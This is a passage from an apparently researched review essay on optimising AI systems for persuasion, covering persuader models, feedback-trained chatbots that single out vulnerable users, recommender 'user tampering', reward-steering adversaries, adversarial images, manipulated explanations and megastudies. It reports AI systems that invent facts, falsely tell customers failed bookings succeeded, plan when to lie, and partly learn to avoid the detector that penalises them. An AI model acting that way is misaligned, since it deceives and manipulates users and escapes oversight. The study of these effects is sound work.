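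The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One possible reason is that it counts each strategy once per game, so inventing more facts after the first adds no further penalty. The model that assigned the penalties also produced the final counts, so the prosecutors may have partly learned to avoid its detection. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, including some from penalised models, which makes this less likely, although the reviewers could already see the verdicts they were checking.

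### Singling out vulnerable users

Rewarding user approval can have the same effect as rewarding belief shift. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is very weak by current standards, but it had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the test conversations. After a few rounds of collecting ratings and retraining, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political views, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

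Most of this is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. In the therapy conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful and gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot that supported them. In the more interesting experiment, only some users behaved this way and the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies to them and good advice to nearly everyone else.

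The chatbot could tell the groups apart from background information about each user. In the main version, this information hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the background didn't mention gullibility. The chatbot only needed some cue that correlated with a different pattern of ratings.

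Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The original chatbot and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced this behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but did improve the test scores. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

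Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot was still rewarded for avoiding an admission of failure, so it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

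### Competing for an audience

Companies and campaigns also have to beat rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this by having two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post compete for the same audience of 20 personas. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the winning versions. A second method, which also trained the models to predict what the personas had thought of each version, usually worked slightly better. El and Zou concluded that models become less honest and less safe as they learn to win audiences.

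The gains were modest. The largest was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's. El and Zou emphasise that disinformation rose by 189% in the same posts. The underlying rates, here for the second method, give a calmer picture:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
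| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The test set had 1,024 items per task, so the 189% rise means about 49 posts instead of 17. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means about three more sales pitches, and disinformation in its posts fell. "Disinformation" here also includes any number that wasn't in the source text. In one example, a post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

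El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Competition again increased populist, us-against-them language, by 19% on average, and misrepresentation, by 18%, but its other effects depended on the audience. With this second audience, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%.

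### Changing the audience instead of the message

All of these systems learned to suit an audience that did not change. A system that deals with the same people repeatedly can also change what they want.

Suppose a reader is equally likely to be in the mood for a left-wing or a right-wing article, and clicks only if the feed shows the right kind. The feed gets five clicks from ten articles. Now suppose that three inflammatory left-wing articles in a row, which the reader clicks only 30% of the time, would turn the reader into a partisan who clicks left-wing articles 80% of the time. Ten articles would then bring in

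$$3 \times 0.3 + 7 \times 0.8 = 6.5 \text{ clicks}$$

A feed rewarded only for the next click would never start showing inflammatory articles, because an inflammatory article yields an expected 0.3 clicks and an ordinary one 0.5. A feed rewarded for total clicks would start showing them whenever it was expected to show more than five articles, because the reader becomes predictable and clicks more. This can happen without a reward that refers to politics or a system that has a concept of a partisan.

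In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated political news recommendations and found that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. They call this "user tampering".

Rewarding only immediate results may not be enough to stop a system from learning to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike trained simple news recommenders to predict the next click, and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. A recommender that happened to make its users more predictable scored better later and was more likely to be copied. Users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further with this replacement than without it. A company that keeps whichever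 version of its feed has the best figures after three months is doing something similar, even if each version optimises only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in very simple test problems but failed in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows that a recommender can score well when judged by preferences it has itself changed. In one simulation, an ordinary recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had after using it, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. Judging only by users' later preferences would therefore favour the ordinary recommender, even though it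 changed those preferences more.

These simulations assume that recommendations change people's interests, so they can't show how much that happens in reality. They do show that an optimiser will use such an effect if it exists and the reward covers a long enough period. Nobody has shown the same for conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two turns.

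### From model audiences to people

One way to test whether a persuader has learned more than the quirks of its training audience is to try it on a different one. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for claims from debate websites and similar sources. A larger Llama model played the listener and gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average shift after three rounds of argument, with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 for comparison:

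| Listener | Untrained 3B model | Trained 3B model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training made the 3B model more persuasive with all three listeners, so what it learned wasn't specific to one of them. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than training did. The untrained model moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama. If the same speaker's effect varies this much between language models, its size on any one of them is a poor guide to its size on people.

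Cheng and You also asked 45 people whether the Llama listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. The participants mostly said they were, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves. Cheng and You also cite earlier work from the AI company Anthropic in which models' ratings of persuasiveness didn't correlate well with human judgements.

Model listeners also differ from people in how they weigh evidence. By default, large models update their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, according to Cheng and colleagues, whereas people depart from it in systematic ways. One common description of how people update is

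$$\text{new odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives 50%. A juror with a β of 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, ends up at 25%. Other jurors overreact, or give more weight to evidence for what they want to believe.

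Simulated audiences can mislead in both directions. A simulated juror that trusts whatever it reads makes lying look more effective than it is, and one that reasons too well gives the optimiser no chance to learn about human biases. Cheng and colleagues trained small persuader models against simulated listeners with a range of these biases. In tests on simulated listeners, but not people, these persuaders shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than ones trained only against rational listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

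El and Zou tested one of their models on 38 people, showing them pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. It is still decent evidence that training on a simulated audience can improve ordinary sales copy.

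Dishonesty can't explain much of that improvement. El and Zou's checks flagged 2.6% of the trained model's pitches for misrepresentation, compared with 2.3% before training. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for about 0.3 of the 6 points. Models trained on real people's changes of belief have also become less accurate, so the drift towards dishonesty probably isn't just a result of using simulated audiences.

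### Familiar strategies

Almost all the tactics these systems learned are familiar. People have long forged confessions, bullied juries, flattered customers and exaggerated what they were selling. Cheng and You found that both small and large models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of what they were arguing for, as a debating coach would recommend. The closest things to a surprise were the prosecutor telling the juror what probability to believe and the chatbot talking customers out of their bookings. But a salesperson with nothing in stock might well discourage customers too, and neither study recorded what experts expected beforehand.

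The experiments were also unlikely to reveal new strategies. Wei and colleagues searched for 42 known strategies, so they would have missed a new one or labelled it as a known one. Training also mostly strengthens what a model already does sometimes, and the untrained prosecutor was already inventing about one fact per game. Once it was inventing six, its reward had reached 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, so a cleverer strategy could have added very little.

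A task in which lying doesn't help would be a better test. The penalised prosecutors came closest to this, and they improved much less. None of these studies compared a trained model with a human persuader, so they can't show that any of the results were superhuman. A human prosecutor would also win nearly every case if they could forge confessions and the juror had to believe them.

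## Laboratory experiments in which algorithms steer human choices and perception

A simulated audience is useful only if it responds as people would, and building it from records of what people actually did makes that more likely. Researchers have people perform a simple task, train a network to predict their next move, and then train a second system to exploit the predictions. They then test the second system on new people. Pressing buttons for small payments is very different from politics, but such simple tasks make it easier to see which weaknesses an optimiser has found.

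### Training an adversary on recorded choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this method on three tasks. In the simplest, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times. If the chosen square was paying on that turn, they saw a smiley face and earned one cent. Otherwise they saw a sad face. Before each turn, an algorithm called the adversary set whether one square, both or neither would pay. It was designed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign each square exactly 25 rewards over the session, so neither was better overall.

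The researchers built the adversary in two steps:

1. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of everything so far from one turn to the next, to predict people's choices. The data came from 484 people who had played without an adversary.
2. They froze this network and used it as a practice opponent. The adversary, a second network trained by reinforcement learning, earned a reward each time the simulated player chose the target.

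The second step ran for up to 900,000 training iterations, which would be far too slow and expensive with live people.

In the test on people, the first network tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used that network's running summary to place the next rewards. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both options carried equal rewards. The same adversary reached 76.4% against the simulated player, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over an even split when it played people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been smaller because the people who supplied the training data differed from those in the test. The adversary may also have learned to exploit errors in the model, much as a headline writer can exploit a faulty reward model.

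### Rewards that nobody sees

People in this game never found out whether the square they didn't choose had a reward. If the right square had one on a turn when they chose left, that reward was lost. So the adversary could use up the right square's rewards on turns when the person would probably choose left, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them.

Suppose that left is the target, and that someone will choose it with 90% probability on half of the turns and 50% probability on the rest. Over 100 turns, that person will choose left about 70 times and right about 30. If the adversary places all 50 rewards on the turns when left is the likely choice, the person will collect about 22.5 of the left square's rewards and 2.5 of the right square's. Left will seem to yield a reward on 32% of tries and right on 8%.

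Simulated games show how the adversary got people into the habit of choosing the target. In one, it began by rewarding the target on every turn. Once the player had settled there, it started wasting the other square's rewards and rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely weakened the preference. When the player strayed, a short burst of rewards on the target brought them back. Another simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing and return to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the other square right after each failed try, when the player had gone back to the target.

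Nobody programmed these tactics, so this is good evidence that an optimiser can find a human weakness its designers didn't specify. A sensible person who saw only these results would also conclude that the target gave better rewards, so the weakness isn't entirely a failure of reasoning. The adversary succeeded largely because it could predict people and they couldn't see what it was hiding.

Its tactics also depended on the kind of learner it had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to play against Q-learning, a standard learning rule that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. They then swapped the opponents. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target:

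| Adversary trained against | Playing a Q-learner | Playing the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it was paired with the other's opponent. The swap involved no live people, but it suggests that this kind of steering requires an accurate model of the target and that no single method works on every learner.

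### Mistakes and trust

Another task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common one but hold back for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. Even so, the 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This was a 23% increase, but only about two more errors in 350 shapes. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people slip more often, but kept them spread out. Bunching them together would probably have made people more cautious.

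The remaining task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded how 232 people invested when repayments were random, then used the data to train two adversaries. One was trained to maximise its own earnings, and the other to equalise the two players' total earnings.

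The selfish version repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random repayments did. The fair version was also generous early, because it couldn't equalise earnings if people invested too little, but later it repaid roughly in proportion to what they invested. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the selfish version or random repayments.

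The selfish strategy would be familiar to any confidence trickster, and no human tricksters played the same role for comparison. The fair version is more notable because it received no reward until the tenth round, so it had to learn which early moves would lead to a reward later. An AI optimised for persuasion would need the same ability to lead someone towards a conclusion step by step. The game shows that this kind of planning can work on real people, at least over ten rounds with five possible repayments in each.

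### Human designers in the same game

The two-square game came from a contest. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had announced the Choice Engineering Competition to find out whether mathematical models of learning could steer people better than psychological principles and intuition. Entrants could fix all the rewards in advance, in the static track, or submit a program that reacted to each person's choices, in the dynamic track. Even in the static track, the number of possible schedules is

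$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these on people, so a designer needs either a model to search with or a good hunch.

Optimising a reward schedule for the wrong model of a learner can work less well than following a simple intuition. In the organisers' simulations, a static schedule optimised for a Q-learner made that learner choose the target 64% of the time. Putting all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end got 55%, while a schedule optimised for a different model of learning got 53%.

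The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people, using a bandit algorithm. The best static schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the results, this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

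The winner only narrowly beat the best intuitive schedule, however. Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students, had entered static schedules based on simple psychological ideas, such as that people rarely switch straight after a reward. *Behind RaCaS*, an account from their team, reports that the best of these scored about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's score. The winner scored about 65%, judging by the published gaps between it and the top dynamic entries.

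The same team won the dynamic track with a program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Colleagues trying out the static schedules had kept saying that they had worked out the logic, which gave the team the idea of building in patterns for people to find. RaCaS rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that people kept discovering a new pattern (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again.

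| Who or what placed the rewards | Could react to choices | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS, designed by people | Yes | 69.8% |
| CATIE schedule, from a model | No | about 65% |
| Best intuitive schedule by the RaCaS team | No | about 64% |

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the model-based approach was the most successful for this task. That fits the static track, which the CATIE schedule won, but the best result overall came from RaCaS, a human-designed program. It is hard to tell from these two winners which approach is better, because only RaCaS could react to each person.

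Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is a more useful comparison, because it could also react and followed the same rules. It did no better than RaCaS. The two systems were tested on different groups of people, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign here of superhuman steering. The students had also improved RaCaS through repeated tests on colleagues, so it too was partly optimised on human responses.

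Human designers also came up with the adversary's main trick, which was to "burn" the other option's compulsory rewards by assigning them when participants were unlikely to choose it. RaCaS assigned these rewards when participants were committed to the target, or at the very end. The static schedules did the same by relying on the idea that people rarely switch after a reward. Burning rewards is therefore a poor example of a counterintuitive strategy, even though the adversary discovered it without help.

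The pattern may not be what made RaCaS so effective. Participants found the other option less rewarding when they tried it, because so many of the rewards were hidden, and this alone could have put them off. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also concede that they can't separate an attraction to patterns from a desire for control or a dislike of risk. A version that hid the same rewards but rewarded choices of the target irregularly would have helped settle this.

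The steering cost people a little money. RaCaS participants won about 25 rewards on average, roughly what they would have won by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the others. Each reward was worth a cent, so the difference was about three cents. People might have explored more if much more money had been at stake.

### Pictures that change category

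Small changes to a photo are known to make image-recognition networks mislabel it. Starting from a photo of a dog, a program can calculate how to adjust each pixel to make the network slightly more likely to label it "cat", make all these adjustments at once, and repeat. The network soon labels the photo a cat, while people still see a dog with a little noise on it. Most researchers took this to mean that human vision is stable against such small changes.

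*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) showed that image changes designed with adversarially trained networks can alter what people see, even though human perception is stable against changes designed with standard networks. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly alter images to fool the network and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The network then relies less on fragile details that people ignore, so changes that still fool it are more likely to involve features that matter to people.

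The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them altered images for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose between nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect. When the researchers used a robust network to design changes that would disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. When they used it to steer people towards a particular new category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real picture from the target category.

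Gaziv and colleagues limited their "small" changes to 30 on a scale where two typical photos are about 130 apart. The scale measures the total change across all the colour values in an image. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would alter every colour value by about 8% of its range, which is enough to notice. People could also recognise features of the new animals in the altered images, so the effect is closer to drawing those features with very little change to the image than to hiding a signal in it.

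Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight tenths of a second made little difference. The method still reached the intended category 55% of the time when it started from arbitrary photos found online. Causing the same amount of disruption typically took about twice as large an image change for people as for the networks.

Of the experiments here, this is the strongest candidate for a discovery that informed people hadn't foreseen, because the published consensus was that such changes wouldn't work on humans. The algorithm may also be superhuman at this task. An artist could easily turn a picture of a dog into a cat, but would probably struggle to do it with so little total change to the image's 150,528 colour values, though nobody has tested this.

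The networks were trained only on labelled photos, with no data on how the participants responded, so this wasn't strictly optimisation on measured human responses. The result shows that a good enough model of people can be used to find their weaknesses before anyone is tested. It also supports the lesson from the choice game that a poor model suggests weaknesses people don't have.

Much subtler changes have much weaker effects. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues capped changes to each colour value at between 2 and 16 levels out of 255. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photo, of an omelette for example, altered in different directions. They had unlimited time to choose which looked more like something else, such as a cat. When changes were capped at 2 levels, people picked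 the version designed to look more like it 52% of the time. A neural network that hadn't been used to make the changes picked that version 85.3% of the time.

The 52% is statistically solid, because 389 people took part, and the effect grew with larger changes. But the test was about as favourable to such a small effect as it could be, because the two pictures were otherwise the same and people had little else to go on. When they had to name what was in a single picture, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on individuals could still matter across a whole population. They also say that their experiments leave open whether the same method could make a politician look more trustworthy, as opposed to more like a cat, which is the important question for persuasion.

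*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fitted models to individual people and used them to design ambiguous images meant to steer each person's answer. Pairs that already look alike, such as crabs and insects or frogs and turtles, were among the easiest to manipulate. However, fitting a model to an individual improved its accuracy by only about 2% over a model fitted to the group.

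### Steering people through AI advice

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied the two-step method to decisions that look more like those in everyday life. People judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact or word had contributed to the recommendation.

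The researchers first trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation, using data from 42 to 80 people per task. They then adjusted the scores in the explanations until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new scores still had to support it overall. This was manipulation by deception, because the explanations gave a false account of the AI's reasons.

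In the harmful version, the goal was to make people treat groups unequally, for example by judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women didn't, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones wouldn't. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing the groups' rates of false positives and false negatives. The altered explanations clearly widened one of these two gaps in three of the four tasks, and the result for toxic text was borderline. In the benign version, the goal was to make people follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. The altered explanations improved people's accuracy in three of the four tasks.

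This worked even with little data and with networks that predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. A rough model of people can apparently be enough to steer them, at least when they are unsure of the answer and the AI seems to know more.

Li and Yin also report that people generally didn't notice anything wrong, based on ratings that showed the altered explanations seemed no less useful, transparent or trustworthy than the genuine ones. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two. The ratings also didn't cover whether the explanation might have been tampered with.

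People become more suspicious when they can see that an AI has been wrong. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. The AI was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds, then started trying to lower the team's score without the students being told.

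The algorithm used a model of how trust changes after right and wrong answers to plan when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team's most accurate member, which made the lie more believable. With a neural network as its model of trust, it significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams that faced it. With a simpler model from psychology, the drop in the other 12 teams' scores could have been due to chance.

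According to Musaffar and colleagues, the students learned to distrust the AI only after it had done significant harm. This learning depended on seeing the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens with political or moral questions. The study also didn't compare the AI with one that was wrong just as often but didn't plan its lies. Any assistant that gives more wrong answers will tend to lower a team's score, so it isn't clear how much the planning added.

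### Optimising for predicted brain activity

Brain activity is another response that an optimiser could try to raise. Scanning people is slow and expensive, so researchers have built models that predict brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts the brain's response to video, sound and text. It draws on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. In principle, someone could use such a model as a reward model and select videos for their predicted effect on a chosen part of the brain.

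Some projects already optimise images or video for their predicted effect on chosen brain regions. *NEvo* (2026) describes an evolutionary method for video. It treats a video's features as genes, turns them into prompts for a video generator, and combines and mutates those that score best on predicted activity in a chosen region. *NeuroVolve* (2025) does this with still images, using models fitted to individual people that cover the visual cortex and the amygdala, a region with an important role in emotion. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also tested optimised images on people in a scanner, to check whether the intended regions responded.

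Raising activity in the amygdala sounds more sinister than the evidence justifies. Many different things activate this brain region, so a picture that does so could be frightening, exciting or merely unusual. Even a perfect prediction of amygdala activity wouldn't show whether someone believed a claim or would act on it.

The predictions are also far from perfect. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) used TRIBE v2 to repeat an earlier study of how people's brains respond to different kinds of chart. The model got the direction right for 11 of 14 effects, compared with about seven expected from guessing. Its successes were mostly in regions that process vision.

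TRIBE did worse at predicting behaviour. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026) found that the moments in a video with the most predicted brain activity were not the ones viewers replayed most. The test used a single average for the whole cortex, and much of the brain's response to rewards happens in deeper regions, so a more specific measure might do better. For now, a platform that wants people to replay its videos would do better to optimise for replays directly, since it can count them for free.

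### From button presses to beliefs

These experiments gave the optimisers big advantages. In the two-square game, the adversary controlled every reward, and players couldn't look up the other square's reward or ask a friend who had played before. The game lasted 100 clicks. Voters and customers have other sources of information and months to change their minds back.

Most participants also had no reason to be suspicious, because they were playing for pennies and nobody had told them that the game was designed to influence them. A warning might have prompted them to try the other square more often, which is an easy and effective defence against hidden rewards. The trivia teams show that people can become wary without a warning, but also that a system can do damage before then.

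The vision experiments are even harder to extend to beliefs. People's visual systems are very similar, so a change to an image that makes one person see a cat will often work on others. Their beliefs vary much more, and depend on things that no system has recorded. People can also think about an argument for a week, whereas someone who sees an image for a fifth of a second has little chance to reconsider.

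Text is also harder to optimise than images. An image program can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount and calculate the effect of each adjustment. Text doesn't allow such tiny steps, because changing a word usually changes the meaning. The vision networks were also trained on huge collections of labelled photos, and no comparable collection records which sentences changed whose minds. Without one, an optimiser searching for the persuasive equivalent of Gaziv and colleagues' images would probably produce messages that work on its own model but not on people, as happened with the ordinary networks.

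The choice experiments are easier to extend to real situations, because some resemble them. A feed largely determines what people see when they open it, and they rarely learn what else it could have shown them. Suppose a company wants its users to prefer short videos to articles, but has promised to promote both equally. It could show the best articles when users are least likely to read them, such as when they are about to close the app. Both would get equal promotion, but users would gradually conclude that the articles weren't worth opening. The company would also have records from millions of people to train on, instead of 484.

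This kind of steering works on habits and expectations and needs no arguments. It could still affect beliefs indirectly, because people who stop opening articles miss what is in them.

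## Whether experts can predict what persuades

Gaziv and colleagues' altered images were surprising because vision researchers had published that they expected the opposite. People who write persuasive messages rarely record what they expect, so there is usually no way to tell whether a successful message was counterintuitive. A few research teams have fixed this by asking people to forecast results they hadn't seen.

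### Guessing which political messages work

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). One message cited a recent poll in which 66% of Americans supported legal marijuana (Yale University press release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). The researchers showed 23,167 people either no messages or messages on three of the issues, then asked for their opinions. They estimated each message's effect from the 67,215 answers.

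The researchers also asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict the messages' effects. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have much bigger effects than they did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced professionals and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

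The professionals also disagreed with each other, according to *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford's post about an interview with Broockman. Their disagreement matters because a strategy is counterintuitive only if it contradicts a shared view of what works. Stafford suspects that campaigners can't set aside their own reaction to an ad when they imagine how it will affect people unlike them.

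A raw hit rate can make forecasters look worse than they are, because the survey results are noisy. Even if everyone in the survey had seen a message, each message would have received only about 390 answers on average. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and individual answers have a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the earlier budget example. Someone who knew every true effect would then agree with the survey about which of two messages was better only about 70% of the time. The comparison between professionals and the public is more reliable, because the same noise lowers both groups' hit rates.

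The test was also hard because campaigners had already chosen to use every one of these messages, so the worst ideas had probably been dropped. Professionals may be quite good at telling a decent message from a terrible one but unable to rank the decent ones.

Experts have made better predictions elsewhere. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages is a small sample, but the study is a reason not to assume that the political result holds for all persuasion.

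### What campaigns gain from testing

Predicting which message will persuade best is possible and useful only if some messages work better than others. The archive of campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed shows that this is true of political video ads. It contains 146 experiments that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns and groups ran through the testing company Swayable. The researchers had access to all of them, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavourable results. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020, and less than that in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so ads that are 50% better or worse than average are common.

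Almost none of the ad features that consultants and academics consider important predicted success consistently from one election to the next. Unreliable labelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The research assistants who labelled the ads often disagreed about how "pushy" an ad was, but they agreed closely on simple features such as the race and sex of the main speaker, and those didn't predict success reliably either.

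Test results seem to stay informative for at least several months. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' data on policy ads that had been tested twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. A campaign can therefore learn which of its ads work while there is still time to use them.

Their simulations start from an estimate that television advertising costs $200 per vote won, so a campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing. The gains from testing reported earlier lower the cost to about $152 per vote for that campaign, and to about $124 for one with $5 million. The larger campaign therefore wins about 60% more votes than it would by spending the same money without testing.

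### Megastudies

Behavioural scientists have run similar contests that measure actions instead of opinions. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a *megastudy* as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, on one sample and with the same objective measure of success. Separate teams usually design the treatments, so researchers can compare ideas that would otherwise have been tested in separate papers on different people.

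In an early megastudy of programmes to get people to exercise, impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the method, 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed 54 four-week programmes and tested them on 61,293 people. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) gives the results. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

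The vaccination megastudies have been larger. In one, described by Duckworth and Milkman, nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received one of 22 sets of text messages about flu shots, or none. All 22 sets increased vaccination, and the most effective said that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Later experiments supported similar wording for both flu and Covid vaccines, and suggested that it works partly by making the offer feel exclusive. Unlike the campaign ads, this success provided a lesson that people could reuse, but only because researchers ran follow-up tests to identify it.

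Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, used that wording in all eight of their interventions. The study covered 3.66 million customers of CVS, another pharmacy chain, and compared those who got reminders about Covid boosters with those who got none. One version also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy by Lyft, a ride-hailing service. Both laypeople and behavioural scientists with PhDs predicted that the free ride would increase vaccination more than the other reminders.

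| Text message | Rise in booster uptake within 30 days (pp) |
|---|---|
| Suggested a day, time and place for the appointment | 1.20 |
| Reported high local infection rates | 1.11 |
| Came from the customer's own pharmacy team | 1.10 |
| Plain reminder | 1.01 |
| Reminder with a free ride | 0.97 |
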